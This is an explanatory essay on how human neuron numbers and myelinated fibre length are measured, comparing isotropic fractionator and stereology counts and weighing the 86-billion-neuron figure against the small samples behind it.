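*The Isotropic Fractionator* (Herculano-Houzel, 2014) describes the procedure in 48 steps. The researcher hardens the brain in a fixative for two to four weeks so that the cell nuclei survive grinding. The researcher then cuts the brain into regions, weighs them, dices the tissue, and grinds about a gram at a time with detergent in a glass tube for 10 to 30 minutes. The detergent dissolves the membranes around the cells but not those around the nuclei. Several rinses collect the nuclei that stick to the glass.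 The researcher then adds DAPI, a dye that binds to DNA and makes every nucleus glow blue under ultraviolet light, and uses a salt solution to bring the liquid to an exactly known volume.

Turning the tube over 10 to 20 times spreads the nuclei evenly. The researcher immediately takes four small samples, known as aliquots, and counts the nuclei in a ten-thousandth of a millilitre of each, on a slide with a ruled grid. Another sample gets an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most types of neuron but not in other cells. The researcher examines at least 500 nuclei and notes what share of them carry the stain. Then

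neurons = nuclei per millilitre × volume in millilitres × NeuN-positive share.

In a made-up example, the four counts average 100 nuclei per ten-thousandth of a millilitre, or 1 million per millilitre. The tube holds 50 millilitres, so it contains 50 million nuclei. If 40% of them carry NeuN, the tissue had 20 million neurons and 30 million other cells. The calculation doesn't use the density or volume of the original tissue, so shrinkage doesn't affect the result. One person can finish a structure within a day.

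The counts behind such a result are small. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, a recent application of the method, the researchers counted between 60 and 300 nuclei in each of four aliquots. Random scatter in a count of n objects is about √n, so the uncertainty is about 6.5% for a total of 240 nuclei and about 3% for 1,200. If 30% of 500 nuclei carry NeuN, chance adds a further uncertainty of about 7% to the number of neurons. With the smallest permitted counts, the combined uncertainty is about 9%, which fits Herculano-Houzel's statement that estimates vary by less than 10% among samples of the same structure. Much of this random error cancels out when the counts from many separate pieces of brain are added together.

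### Errors in the fractionator

Some errors always lower the count, so they don't cancel out. Nuclei can break during grinding, stick to the walls of the tube, or be thrown out with the liquid that the researcher removes after centrifuging the sample. Miller and colleagues report that this loss was a major criticism of early versions of the method. Incomplete grinding also lowers the count, because nuclei inside a lump of tissue can't be counted. Herculano-Houzel guards against this by holding the tube up to the light and grinding until no specks are visible.

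Cutting up the brain also introduces error, and she describes it as the step that limits how reliable the individual counts are. But a misplaced cut doesn't change the whole-brain total as long as the researcher processes both pieces.

The method also assumes that every cell has exactly one nucleus, and that every neuron's nucleus carries detectable NeuN. Herculano-Houzel lists several exceptions to the second assumption: Purkinje cells (the large output neurons of the cerebellum), mitral cells (which relay signals about smell), neurons of the inferior olive (a structure in the brainstem), and the light-sensitive cells of the eye. Walløe and colleagues give 28 million Purkinje cells and 109 billion granule cells for the cerebellum, so missing every Purkinje cell would lower the count there by less than 0.03%. The missed types could make a noticeable difference in the brainstem, where neurons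 are scarcer.

Poor staining is potentially more serious than these known exceptions because it could affect any type of neuron. Tissue that has spent more than about two months in fixative needs a heat treatment before the antibody will bind properly. A neuron that doesn't take up the stain still has a blue nucleus, so the total cell count stays right, but the neuron is counted as non-neuronal. This makes the neuron count too low and the ratio of other cells to neurons too high. Researchers can't check the cell's shape and surroundings because the grinding has destroyed both.

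### Do the methods agree?

Miller and colleagues made the most direct comparison, in the primary visual cortex of a single 53-year-old chimpanzee, an easily recognised area at the back of the brain. They flattened the right hemisphere's visual cortex, cut it into 61 pieces, dissolved them and counted the nuclei both by eye and with a flow cytometer, which passes particles one by one through a laser beam. They used the optical fractionator on sections from the left hemisphere.

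| Method | Hemisphere | Volume of the area | All cells | Neurons | Neurons per cubic millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic fractionator, by eye | Right | 5,275 mm³ | 998 million | 652 million | 126,000 |
| Isotropic fractionator, flow cytometer | Right | 5,275 mm³ | 1,016 million | 665 million | 128,000 |
| Optical fractionator | Left | about 4,800 mm³ | 961 million | 695 million | 146,000 |

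The totals are within 6% of each other for all cells and within 7% for neurons. The densities differ more. Stereology found 16% more neurons per cubic millimetre than the count by eye, but the area was about 9% smaller in the hemisphere used for stereology, which brought the totals closer together. Shrinkage of the sections could explain both differences. A real difference between the hemispheres could too, and the study can't separate that from a difference between the methods. The comparison makes a twofold error in either method unlikely, at least in this kind of tissue. One area in one animal is too small a sample to rule out an error of 10 or 15%, and the result may not apply to the cerebellum, where stereology and the fractionator differ by tens of billions of neurons.

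According to Herculano-Houzel, a 2014 study of glial cells by Bahney and von Bartheld also found that the fractionator and stereology gave similar results. That study included a third method, based on measuring DNA. She describes both groups as independent, though she thanks Jon Kaas, the senior author of the chimpanzee study, for supporting the fractionator's development. *Comparison of estimates of neuronal number* (Ngwenya, Williams and colleagues, 2017) compared the fractionator and stereology in day-old chicks.

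The fractionator may also give different results each time it is used. Researchers have mostly used it to compare species, whose neuron numbers usually differ so much that a moderate error hardly matters. Comparisons within a species require more precision because the differences are smaller. *The reliability of the isotropic fractionator method* (Neves, Guimarães and colleagues, 2019) cites comparisons between strains of mice, which suggest that the method is consistent enough to detect these differences. Consistent counts can still be inaccurate, though. If a laboratory lost a tenth of the nuclei every time, all its counts would be 10% too low.

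### Tagging every nucleus in a strip of cortex

A more laborious approach is to keep the tissue whole and identify every nucleus in it. In *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, Plaza-Alonso and colleagues did this for area 21, part of the temporal lobe, in two men and a woman aged 53 to 66. They stained sections 50 micrometres thick with DAPI and NeuN and photographed them at many depths with a confocal microscope, which records one thin layer at a time. Anatomists then used software to mark each nucleus in strips 200 micrometres wide that ran from the surface of the cortex to the white matter. They used inclusion and exclusion planes at the edges of the strips, as in stereology, but counted every nucleus inside.

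Of 13,473 nuclei, 4,135 (31%) belonged to neurons. The share ranged from 11% in the outermost layer to 55% in the layer just below it. The fractionator would have hidden this variation, because it mixes the layers together. Another 3,336 belonged to blood vessels, which the anatomists recognised by the way the nuclei line up in tubes. They took the remaining 6,002 to be glia.

Human brains usually reach the laboratory hours after death, so Plaza-Alonso and colleagues also tested in mice whether a delay before fixation changes the result. Neurons made up 63% of the cells both in brains they fixed at once and in those they left for five hours. They had fixed the human brains within four hours, so the delay is unlikely to have skewed the share of neurons they found in humans.

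The share of cells that are neurons is a good basis for comparing methods, because shrinkage affects all cells in a piece of tissue and largely cancels out of a ratio. An earlier fractionator study, which Plaza-Alonso and colleagues cite, found 2.64 non-neuronal cells per neuron in the temporal cortex of one 65-year-old woman. That makes 27% of the cells neurons, close to their own result. But a study that identified cells by their RNA, in surgical samples from two men in their thirties, found only 1.4 such cells per neuron, or 42% neurons, in the middle temporal gyrus, the fold that contains most of area 21. Age, the source of the tissue or the way of recognising neurons might explain the difference, but with so few people in each study, it could also be ordinary variation.

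Densities are harder to compare. Plaza-Alonso and colleagues don't report any for neurons, but their total volume of 0.39 cubic millimetres would imply about 10,600 neurons per cubic millimetre. That volume doesn't match their description of the strips. Six strips of the stated width and thickness, in a cortex about 3 millimetres deep, total only 0.18 cubic millimetres, which would imply about 23,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. One example block in the paper supports the higher density, with 62 neurons in 0.003 cubic millimetres, or about 21,000 per cubic millimetre.

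Even 23,000 neurons per cubic millimetre is little more than half the roughly 41,000 that the Danish totals imply for the temporal lobe, and well under half the densities printed in the table. At that density, the men's 120 cubic centimetres of temporal cortex would contain about 2.8 billion neurons rather than 4.9 billion. Shrinkage could explain much of the difference, since tissue that shrinks by 20% in each direction becomes almost twice as dense. Area 21 may also be less dense than the temporal lobe as a whole. If these explanations don't account for the difference, at least one of the methods produces a wrong count.

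## How many neurons does a human brain have?

Two studies, covering nine people in total, have counted the neurons in whole human brains. Goriely looked for others and found none. Roberto Lent worked on both studies, and both used the isotropic fractionator, but the four men in the first had 86 billion neurons on average and the five women in the second had 67 billion. Researchers have examined single parts of the brain in many more people, but results from different methods differ most for the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons.

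### Four men and five women

Azevedo and colleagues obtained four men's brains from a brain bank at the University of São Paulo. The men had died at 50, 51, 54 and 71 of causes unrelated to the nervous system, and interviews with their families gave no sign of mental decline. Each brain took four to six weeks to process, which helps explain why the study included only four. The brains had 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons (mean ± standard deviation), of which 69.0 ± 6.7 billion were in the cerebellum and 16.3 ± 2.2 billion were in the cortex, including its white matter.

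The total leaves out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the autopsy cut wasn't at the same level in every brain. The omission can't matter much, since the rest of the brainstem and the deep structures of the cerebrum together contained only 8.4 billion cells of any kind. The choice of brains is a bigger concern. Azevedo and colleagues kept the 71-year-old in the sample, though he was much older than the other three men, because his brain had about as many cells as theirs and slightly more neurons. Including a brain because it resembles the others makes the sample look more uniform than people really are. If his neuron count was the highest of the four, the other three averaged 83 billion.

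The 16 billion neurons usually credited to the cortex include those counted in its white matter. Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, give 12.4 billion for the grey matter in the 2009 study, which leaves about 4 billion for the white matter. White matter does contain scattered neurons, but the 2009 researchers separated the two tissues with a scalpel, so some of the 4 billion may have been in grey matter left attached to the white matter.

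The women's counts come from *Cell number changes in Alzheimer's disease relate to dementia, not to plaques and tangles* (Andrade-Moraes, Oliveira-Pinto and colleagues, 2013), which examined whether the disease changes the number of cells in the brain. The healthy comparison group was five women aged 71 to 84 without dementia. Lent gave Goriely their individual values, and the last column is neurons divided by weight.

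| Brain weight | Neurons | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|
| 1,014 g | 72.0 billion | 71 million |
| 1,289 g | 72.1 billion | 56 million |
| 1,364 g | 67.3 billion | 49 million |
| 1,386 g | 62.1 billion | 45 million |
| 1,403 g | 63.3 billion | 45 million |

### From nine brains to everybody

Azevedo and colleagues didn't publish the men's individual counts, and Goriely writes that his repeated requests for the data went unanswered. But the paper gives the lowest count (78.82 billion), the highest (95.40), the mean (86.06) and the standard deviation (8.12), which are enough to work out the other two because there were only four brains. All four counts must total 344.24 billion, so the missing two total 170.02 and average 85.01. The standard deviation gives the distance between them. The squared distances of all four counts from the mean must add up to 3 × 8.12², or about 198, and the two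 known counts contribute about 140. For the missing counts to contribute the other 58, they must lie 5.29 billion above and below 85.01, at about 90.3 and 79.7 billion.

The four men therefore had 78.82, 79.72, 90.30 and 95.40 billion neurons. None of them was within 4 billion of the famous average.

Goriely then calculates a 95% confidence interval for each average, m ± t × s / √n:

men: 86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1 / √4 = 86.1 ± 12.9, or about 73 to 99 billion

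women: 67.3 ± 2.776 × 4.7 / √5 = 67.3 ± 5.8, or about 61.5 to 73 billion.

The two intervals barely touch, and the old figure of 100 billion is just above the men's. Both intervals are for averages, so the "61 to 99 billion" in Goriely's abstract, which runs from the bottom of the women's interval to the top of the men's, isn't a range for individual brains. For individuals he gives 62 to 94 billion, but the upper number must be a slip, because his highest value is 95.4 billion.

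The average of all nine brains is

(344.2 + 336.8) / 9 ≈ 76 billion.

The nine people form two groups that differ in sex, age and brain weight. The women had at most 72.1 billion neurons and the men at least 78.8 billion, and the pooled average falls between those two figures. Treating the nine as a single random sample would give a 95% interval of about 67 to 85 billion, which excludes 86 billion, but would ignore the differences between the groups.

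### Why did the women have fewer?

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. If men and women like these had the same average, a gap this large would appear about 1% of the time, given the spread within each group (Welch's t-test).

The cerebellum accounts for at least 13 billion of the 19 billion missing neurons. According to Castro-Fonseca and colleagues, Andrade-Moraes and colleagues found 11.8 billion neurons in the women's cortex, only about half a billion fewer than in the men's grey matter. (Castro-Fonseca and colleagues mention six women rather than five, so the samples may not match exactly.) That leaves at most 55.5 billion for the women's cerebellum, compared with 69 billion for the men's.

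Sex is unlikely to explain the gap of 13 billion neurons. Oliveira-Pinto, Andrade-Moraes and colleagues (2016), in *Do age and sex impact on the absolute cell numbers*, used the fractionator on the cerebella of 17 men and 14 women and found no difference between the sexes. If cerebella vary about as much as they did among the four men, a true difference of 13 billion would be more than five times the random error of that comparison and would almost certainly have been detected. They did find more neurons in men in the medial temporal lobe, the region around the hippocampus, but the difference (525 million in men and 347 million in women) is only about a hundredth of the gap.

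Age does not explain the difference any better. The same cerebella, which came from people aged 25 to 92, showed no loss of neurons with age. *Neocortical neuron number in humans* (Pakkenberg and Gundersen, 1997) did find a loss in the neocortex, which Walløe and colleagues put at about 85,000 neurons a day. The women were roughly 20 years older than the men, so at that rate they would have lost an extra 0.6 billion neurons. But Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found no loss in the cortex among 43 people aged 25 to 87 without dementia or signs of brain disease.

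Brain weight doesn't clearly explain the gap between the men's and women's neuron counts. The men's brains averaged 1,509 grams and the women's 1,291. If neurons increased in proportion to weight, scaling the women's average count up to the men's average weight would give about 79 billion neurons and close more than half of the gap. But among the five women, the two heaviest brains had the fewest neurons and the lightest had almost the most, though with so few brains this could be a coincidence. If counts were proportional to weight, they should also vary about as much as the weights do, but the standard deviation of the men's counts was only 9% of the average, compared with 20% for their brain weights.

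Larger samples suggest a weak link between brain weight and neuron count. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found more neurons in heavier lobes of the cortex, but the men in their study had brains 15% heavier than the women's and only 3% more cortical neurons. Weight may therefore explain some of the gap, in which case 86 billion is too high for the average man, because the four men's brains were unusually heavy. The brains of the 32 men in the Castro-Fonseca study, which came from the same brain bank, averaged 1,304 grams. If neuron count were strictly proportional to weight, they would have averaged about 74 billion neurons.

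Differences in dissection can't explain much of the gap, since a misplaced cut doesn't change the total. Lost nuclei could explain it, because a team that lost a fifth of the cerebellar nuclei in one study but not in the other would produce a gap of about the observed size. Goriely suggests that unnoticed errors like this may differ from one experiment to the next, and complains that we have no real information about how much the method varies. He is right that the two studies can't settle this, because each brain was processed only once.

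The last possible explanation is ordinary variation between people. In 2015 Herculano-Houzel, von Bartheld and two colleagues suggested that it might account for differences of 25% or more, especially in small human samples. Goriely objects that variation on that scale should also have appeared within each study, and a rough calculation supports him. If the standard deviation among people were 25%, or about 19 billion neurons, averages of four and five brains could easily differ by 19 billion. But the combined standard deviation within the two groups was only about 6 billion. If the true figure were 19 billion and neuron counts followed a bell curve, the chance of both groups being that uniform would be roughly one in 400. The actual chance is somewhat higher, because the oldest man was included for being similar to the others.

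### The replies to Goriely

Lent (2025) replied in the same journal with *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. He defends the counting method, stressing that human brains are complex to work with after death and that it is important to use a marker that labels all neurons and nothing else. He argues that understanding development and disease requires good counts, and recommends caution in using the estimates.

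Lent's side has a good case. Azevedo and colleagues wrote in 2009 that exact numbers probably vary a great deal between people, and they considered the comparison with other species more important. The pattern in other primates predicts 94 billion neurons for a brain of the men's average weight, whereas a rodent brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh about 45 kilograms. An error of 10 or 20 billion neurons wouldn't change the conclusion that the human brain is built like that of a large primate. The title of Lent's reply is harder to defend. The difficulty of the work explains the small sample but doesn't narrow the interval, and "the human brain" presumably includes women's brains, for which his own group found an average of 67 billion neurons.

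Christopher von Bartheld replied separately in *Understanding and misunderstanding cell counts of the human brain* (2025). According to a blog post, *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), he concedes that it would be absurd to say that every brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, but thinks it reasonable to look for rough estimates and ranges. The post also lists reasons why neuron counts differ between people, without making clear which of them are his. People with Down syndrome may have 40% fewer neurons, and malnutrition before or after birth can hold back the growth of neurons. The post suggests that some of the five women may have been malnourished because they were born during or shortly after the Second World War.

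The dates only partly fit. Andrade-Moraes and colleagues published in October 2013, so a woman who died at 71 was born no later than 1942, and one who died at 84 no later than 1929. But early malnutrition fits the location of the gap better than sex or age. According to Walløe and colleagues, about 85% of the granule cells in the cerebellum form after birth, whereas most neurons of the neocortex are present at birth. A badly nourished infant could plausibly grow up with a normal number of neurons in the cortex and too few in the cerebellum. Without records of what these women ate as children, this is only a guess.

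No further count of whole brains seems to have followed. In April 2026 Plaza-Alonso and colleagues wrote that the total number of brain cells was still hard to determine precisely because of problems with the methods.

### The cortex, in larger samples

The cortex has been studied in far more people, but a larger sample doesn't correct any errors in the method. Pakkenberg and Gundersen examined 94 Danish brains, a consecutive series from the general population. Women averaged 19 billion neocortical neurons and men 23 billion, with individuals ranging from 14.7 to 32.0 billion.

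Castro-Fonseca and colleagues dissolved cortical grey matter from 32 men and 11 women and found an average of 10.2 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 1.7 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 9.7 to 10.7 billion. They counted only the left hemisphere and doubled the result, which is reasonable because Azevedo and colleagues had found no significant difference between the two sides. They also left out the medial temporal lobe, but including it would raise the total to only about 11 billion.

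That is roughly half the Danish figure. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) gives the range in the Brazilian study as 7.2 to 14.4 billion, so the Brazilian with the most cortical neurons had slightly fewer than the Dane with the least. Real differences between two populations are very unlikely to be that large.

The Danish and Brazilian counts differ because of neuron density, which was about 44 million per cubic centimetre in Denmark and 22 million per gram in Brazil. A cubic centimetre of grey matter weighs only slightly more than a gram, so the two units are nearly equivalent. The amounts of tissue were similar, at 514 cubic centimetres for Danish men and 437 for Danish women, and an average of 485 grams of grey matter in Brazil. The direct count by Plaza-Alonso and colleagues, from only three people, also implies a density well below the Danish one, which gives the lower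 figure some independent support.

The studies also differ on whether men have more neurons than women. The Danish men had 4 billion more than the women, while the Brazilian men and women averaged 10.3 and 10.0 billion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the Danish difference would explain only about a fifth of the gap between the two whole-brain studies.

Other estimates fall in between. Pittella credits the German anatomist Haug with an average of 16.5 billion neurons in 111 people, but Castro-Fonseca and colleagues cite him for about 13 billion in 81 people. Walløe and colleagues used stereology on the entire cerebrum, including white matter and deep structures, in four Danes aged 62 to 71. They counted 24, 17, 18 and 16 billion neurons, an average of 19 billion. Azevedo and colleagues' figures for everything except the cerebellum add up to a similar total, 17 billion.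 But Walløe's four brains varied so much that the interval for the average is 13 to 24 billion, which is too wide for the comparison to reveal a moderate difference between the methods.

### The disagreement about the cerebellum

Stereology also gives higher numbers than the fractionator in the cerebellum, where there are many more neurons to count. *A quantitative study of the human cerebellum with unbiased stereological techniques* (Andersen, Korbo and Pakkenberg, 1992) estimated 101 billion granule cells in five elderly men, with a standard deviation of 13%. The 95% interval for that average is about 85 to 117 billion, compared with about 58 to 80 billion for the four men in the fractionator study. A second stereological study in 2003, which Walløe and colleagues summarise, found 109 billion in 19 men aged 19 to 84. Lange's older estimate of 70 billion, which the 1988 compilation used,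 is close to the fractionator's result.

The cerebellum accounts for most of the difference between a total of 86 billion and one of over 120 billion. Subtracting the fractionator's counts from the partial counts behind Herculano-Houzel's higher total gives

cerebellum: 101 − 69 = 32 billion

cortex: 21 to 26 − 16 = 5 to 10 billion.

About four fifths of the disagreement is therefore in the cerebellum. With 109 billion granule cells, the share is slightly higher.

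Incomplete staining can explain only part of the difference. Azevedo and colleagues found 85 billion cells of all kinds in the cerebellum, which would fall short of 101 billion even if every one were a neuron. If only 4 billion were glia, as in the stereological count, and the rest were neurons, the fractionator's neuron count would rise to 81 billion. To explain the remaining difference, either the fractionator lost between a fifth and a quarter of the nuclei, or the stereological counts are too high, for example because the counting boxes were taller than the researchers thought. Brain size doesn't explain the difference, because the four Brazilian brains were heavier than the average of about 1,400 grams for Danish men.

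Kiessling and colleagues provided an unexpected check by using stereology on the cerebella of 14 children who had died between their first day and 11 months of age. According to a review by Walløe and colleagues, each half of the cerebellum had 5.9 billion granule cells at one month and 37.6 billion at 10 or 11 months. The review's summary table lists these numbers next to adult totals without indicating that they cover only half the organ, so they are easy to misread. The totals for the whole cerebellum are about 12 billion at one month and 75 billion at 10 or 11 months.

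The infant count of 75 billion is much closer to the 69 and 70 billion that Azevedo and Lange reported than to 101 or 109 billion. The same infants had about 28 million Purkinje cells, which is also the adult number in the 2003 study, so the two stereological studies agree about the large cells. For both to be right about the small granule cells, another 34 billion would have to form after the age of 11 months. This is possible, since the number had already grown more than sixfold in ten months. But if few granule cells form after the first year, either the adult count is too high or the infant count is too low. Granule cells are the most likely to be miscounted because they are tiny and tightly packed.

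### The most careful answer

The table gives the main counts in billions of neurons. Ranges show the spread across individual brains, and numbers after ± are standard deviations.

| Region | Study | Method | Brains | Mean | Range or spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain without medulla, men | Azevedo and colleagues | Fractionator | 4 | 86 | 79–95 |
| Whole brain, women | Andrade-Moraes and colleagues | Fractionator | 5 | 67 | 62–72 |
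| Cortex with white matter, men | Azevedo and colleagues | Fractionator | 4 | 16 | ± 2.2 |
| Cortical grey matter without medial temporal lobe | Castro-Fonseca and colleagues | Fractionator | 43 | 10 | 7.2–14.4 |
| Neocortex | Pakkenberg and Gundersen | Stereology | 94 | 19 (women), 23 (men) | 14.7–32.0 |
| Whole cerebrum | Walløe and colleagues | Stereology | 4 | 19 | 16–24 |
| Cerebellum, men | Azevedo and colleagues | Fractionator | 4 | 69 | ± 6.7 |
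| Cerebellum, granule cells, elderly men | Andersen and colleagues | Stereology | 5 | 101 | ± 13 |
| Cerebellum, granule cells, men aged 19 to 84 | 2003 study, in Walløe and colleagues | Stereology | 19 | 109 | not given |
| Cerebellum, granule cells, infants of 10–11 months | Kiessling, in Walløe and colleagues | Stereology | some of 14 | 75 | not given |

Isotropic fractionator counts of nine adult human brains ranged from 62 to 95 billion neurons, most of them in the cerebellum, while stereological counts of the brain's parts add up to more than 120 billion.

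## How long are the brain's myelinated fibres?

The usual figure for the brain's long-distance wiring is 150,000 to 180,000 kilometres of myelinated fibre. It comes from a small group of Danish researchers around Bente Pakkenberg, whose 1997 study also gave the high neuron counts for the neocortex. Like many stereological cell counts, it is a density multiplied by a volume. The density is harder to get for fibres than for cells, because a fibre in a flat slice of white matter appears only as a small ring or oval, with no length to measure.

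### From rings on a slice to kilometres

Anatomists call each ring or oval a profile. Suppose that all the fibres in a block of tissue run at right angles to the cut. Then 1,000 profiles per square millimetre mean 1,000 millimetres of fibre in each cubic millimetre, so the number of profiles per unit area equals the length density. Fibres parallel to the cut hardly ever cross it. In between, a straight piece of fibre of length l, tilted by an angle θ from the perpendicular, spans a height of only l × cos θ, and the chance that a cut hits it shrinks in the same proportion. Over all directions in space, with θ between 0 and 90 degrees, cos θ averages exactly one half. A randomly oriented cut therefore meets half as many fibres as a perpendicular one, and the researcher doubles the count to make up for it:

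length density = 2 × Q / A

total length = length density × volume of white matter

Q is the number of profiles and A is the area in which the researcher counted them.

Fibres in white matter run in bundles, so the direction of the cut has to be random. Tang and Nyengaard (1997) described a way to do this in *A stereological method for estimating the total length and size*, and Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2003) give the details in *Stereology of Neuronal Connections*. They cast each small piece of tissue in a ball of resin, let the ball roll freely, embedded it again in whatever position it landed and cut a section 0.1 micrometres thick. They stained the tissue with osmium and toluidine blue and counted myelinated fibres under a light microscope.

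Their numbers make a good worked example. From each brain they examined eight sections, with two counting frames of 165 square micrometres on each, and counted about 300 profiles. That gives

A = 8 × 2 × 165 = 2,640 square micrometres

length density = 2 × 300 / 2,640 ≈ 0.227 micrometres per cubic micrometre,

or 227 kilometres per cubic centimetre. The ten brains had 439 cubic centimetres of white matter on average, so the total comes to about 100,000 kilometres. The published lengths average 102,000. All the tissue they looked at in one brain had about the area of a fine hair in cross-section, and each fibre they counted stood for more than 300 kilometres.

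### The totals are for 20-year-olds

The most quoted totals come from a 2003 study by Marner, Nyengaard, Tang and Pakkenberg, which Marner (2012) describes in her thesis, *Communication among Neurons*. The researchers used the brains of 18 men and 18 women, aged 18 to 93, who had led normal daily lives until shortly before they died. They cut one hemisphere of each brain into slabs, chose about eight at regular intervals and laid a plastic sheet with evenly spaced holes over each one. Wherever a hole lay over white matter, they took a sample with a needle one millimetre wide. They otherwise followed the procedure of the earlier work, counting 300 to 400 fibres per brain at a magnification of about 10,000.

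They then fitted a trend line for age. The table gives its values at 20 and 80.

| Sex and age | Length density | White matter | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 20 | 321 km/cm³ | 550 cm³ | 176,000 km |
| Men, 80 | 229 km/cm³ | 423 cm³ | 97,200 km |
| Women, 20 | 310 km/cm³ | 484 cm³ | 149,000 km |
| Women, 80 | 221 km/cm³ | 372 cm³ | 82,000 km |

The decline is steep, at about 1% a year or 45% between the ages of 20 and 80:

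length at age a ≈ length at 20 × 0.99^(a − 20).

At 50, that leaves roughly 130,000 kilometres in men and 110,000 in women. By this method, a typical adult therefore has well under 150,000 kilometres, and the familiar range applies to people at the start of adulthood. Only 13 of the 36 brains came from people aged 45 or younger.

Nobody followed the same people as they aged. The oldest subjects were born decades before the youngest, when people had slightly smaller brains, and Marner thinks this could explain up to 5 percentage points of the 45% loss. Some of the rest may be a loss of myelin but not of axons, since an axon that has lost its sheath isn't counted even if it still works.

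Others who repeated the figure have tended to leave out the age. In *Aging and the human neocortex*, Pakkenberg and her colleagues gave 150,000 to 180,000 kilometres for young people and mentioned the large decline. BioNumbers' *Length of myelinated nerve fibers in brain* lists the same range for humans in general, with "at age 20" only in a comment. AI Impacts gives Marner's two totals for "female brains" and "males" without an age.

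### How well do the Danish results agree?

Tang and colleagues had measured the myelinated fibres of five younger women, with an average age of 38, and five older ones, with an average age of 74. The average length was 118,000 kilometres in the younger group and 86,000 in the older. Both are close to the values Marner's trend line predicts for women of those ages, about 126,000 and 87,000 kilometres.

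The individual women fit the line less well. The 18-year-old had 121,000 kilometres, but the line predicts 152,000, and the 30-year-old had 114,000. A 57-year-old had the most, 129,000, and a 90-year-old had 102,000, more than three of the four other women in the older group. Ten brains are too few to overturn a trend based on 36, but they don't support a figure as high as 149,000 for a woman of 20.

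The group also measured healthy controls in its studies of schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease. Ten women with an average age of 84 averaged 78,900 kilometres of myelinated fibre, almost exactly what the line predicts. Nine men with an average age of 60 averaged 137,000 kilometres, about 15% more than predicted. Neither study detected a difference in total length between patients and controls, though each had only eight patients.

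Marner puts the sampling error for one brain at about 10%. When she recounted three brains, two of the densities changed by less than 3%, but the third rose by 17%, from 237 to 277 kilometres per cubic centimetre. She considered the differences negligible, and they are when comparing age groups, because such errors average out. But they show how much one brain's result can depend on the counting.

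No laboratory outside this group seems to have repeated the measurement on whole human hemispheres. *Sex Differences in the White Matter and Myelinated Fibers of APP/PS1 Mice* uses the same formula, which shows that the method can be used elsewhere, but its mouse data can't confirm a human total.

### What the method leaves out

Shrinkage is the error Marner worries about most. It inflates a length density just as it inflates a cell density. In the 2003 study, sections lost 5.9% of their area during processing, and the researchers corrected for it. In the later studies the loss ranged from 9 to 16%, although, as she notes, identical methods should have given identical shrinkage. Her thesis gives two versions of the correction, one dividing by 1 − shrinkage and the other by 1 + shrinkage. Only the second lowers the density, as it should. She gives that version for the fibre studies, so the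 first is probably a misprint. If the researchers had used the first, the totals would be about 13% too high.

Axons without myelin are missing altogether, and Marner says plainly that she has no data on them. They could matter a great deal because thin fibres pack an enormous length into very little space. A bare axon 0.3 micrometres thick has a cross-section of 0.07 square micrometres. If such axons filled just 1% of the white matter, they would add

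0.01 / 0.07 ≈ 0.14 micrometres per cubic micrometre,

or about 140 kilometres per cubic centimetre. In a brain with 475 cubic centimetres of white matter, that comes to some 67,000 kilometres. This is an illustration and not an estimate, since the true percentage is unknown. But Tang and colleagues found that myelinated fibres took up only about a third of the white matter, so there is room for bare axons among the glia and blood vessels. The published totals are lengths of myelinated fibre, and nobody should read them as the length of all axons in the white matter.

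Marner's totals also omit myelinated axons inside the grey matter. AI Impacts treats this as a minor point because myelin is rare in the cortex, but electron microscopy suggests otherwise. *Ultrastructural Alterations of Myelinated Fibers and Oligodendrocytes in the Prefrontal Cortex*, a study of schizophrenia, reports an average of 1,495 myelinated fibres in 14,850 square micrometres of layer V, one of the deeper layers of the cortex, in people without the disease. It reports 4,560 in 15,800 square micrometres of white matter, so layer V had 35% as many per unit area. If all 500 or so cubic centimetres of cortical grey matter had the same density of fibres as layer V, they would add about 40,000 to 56,000 kilometres to Marner's totals, depending on age. The upper layers contain less myelin, so the real addition is probably smaller, but unlikely to be trivial.

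The thinnest myelinated fibres seem to be a smaller problem. Liewald and colleagues found axons as thin as 0.16 micrometres in human white matter, close to the limit of what a light microscope can resolve. But the Danish researchers were counting myelin sheaths, which are wider. Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues (2025) report in *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* that the axon makes up on average 54% of the fibre's width. At that ratio, a 0.16-micrometre axon belongs to a fibre about 0.3 micrometres wide.

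Ruthig and colleagues also provide a way to test whether researchers using light microscopes missed many thin fibres. They used an electron microscope to photograph tissue from five donors aged 60 to 78, and trained a neural network to outline the fibres, about 384,000 in all. The median width was 1.19 micrometres in the corpus callosum, the bridge between the hemispheres, and 0.94 micrometres just beneath the cortex, where short connections are common. If the Danish researchers had missed the thin fibres, the typical fibre they counted should be wider than these medians. Marner's geometric mean, which for widths like these is close to the median, is 0.79 micrometres at age 20 and 0.89 at 80, so her count shows no sign of missing thin fibres. Tang and colleagues' averages of 1.14 and 1.28 are higher, and they may have overlooked some thin fibres, which would also help explain why the density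 in their younger women was lower than Marner's line predicts.

Comparing densities directly is harder because the result depends on which way the fibres ran. The prefrontal study's 4,560 fibres amount to 289,000 per square millimetre of white matter, while Marner's random sections would show about 160,000 in a man of 20. If the prefrontal fibres all crossed the cut at right angles, their length density was 289 kilometres per cubic centimetre, a little less than Marner's 321. If they ran in all directions, it was 577, and Marner's method missed nearly half the fibre length.

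### Checking against the corpus callosum

The corpus callosum avoids this ambiguity because its fibres run side by side. In a section cut squarely across them, the number of fibres per unit area equals the length density, without the factor of two. Rosen and Halgren (2022) collected the published densities in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*. Aboitiz and colleagues found 370,000 fibres per square millimetre in 1992, and Liewald and colleagues found 283,000 after correction for shrinkage. In prefrontal white matter, Zikopoulos and Barbas found about 350,000 myelinated axons per square millimetre. These densities equal 370, 283 and 350 kilometres per cubic centimetre, or somewhat more where fibres ran at an angle. Marner's densities for 20-year-olds, 310 and 321, lie in the middle of this range, so a large error in her density is unlikely, at least for myelinated fibres.

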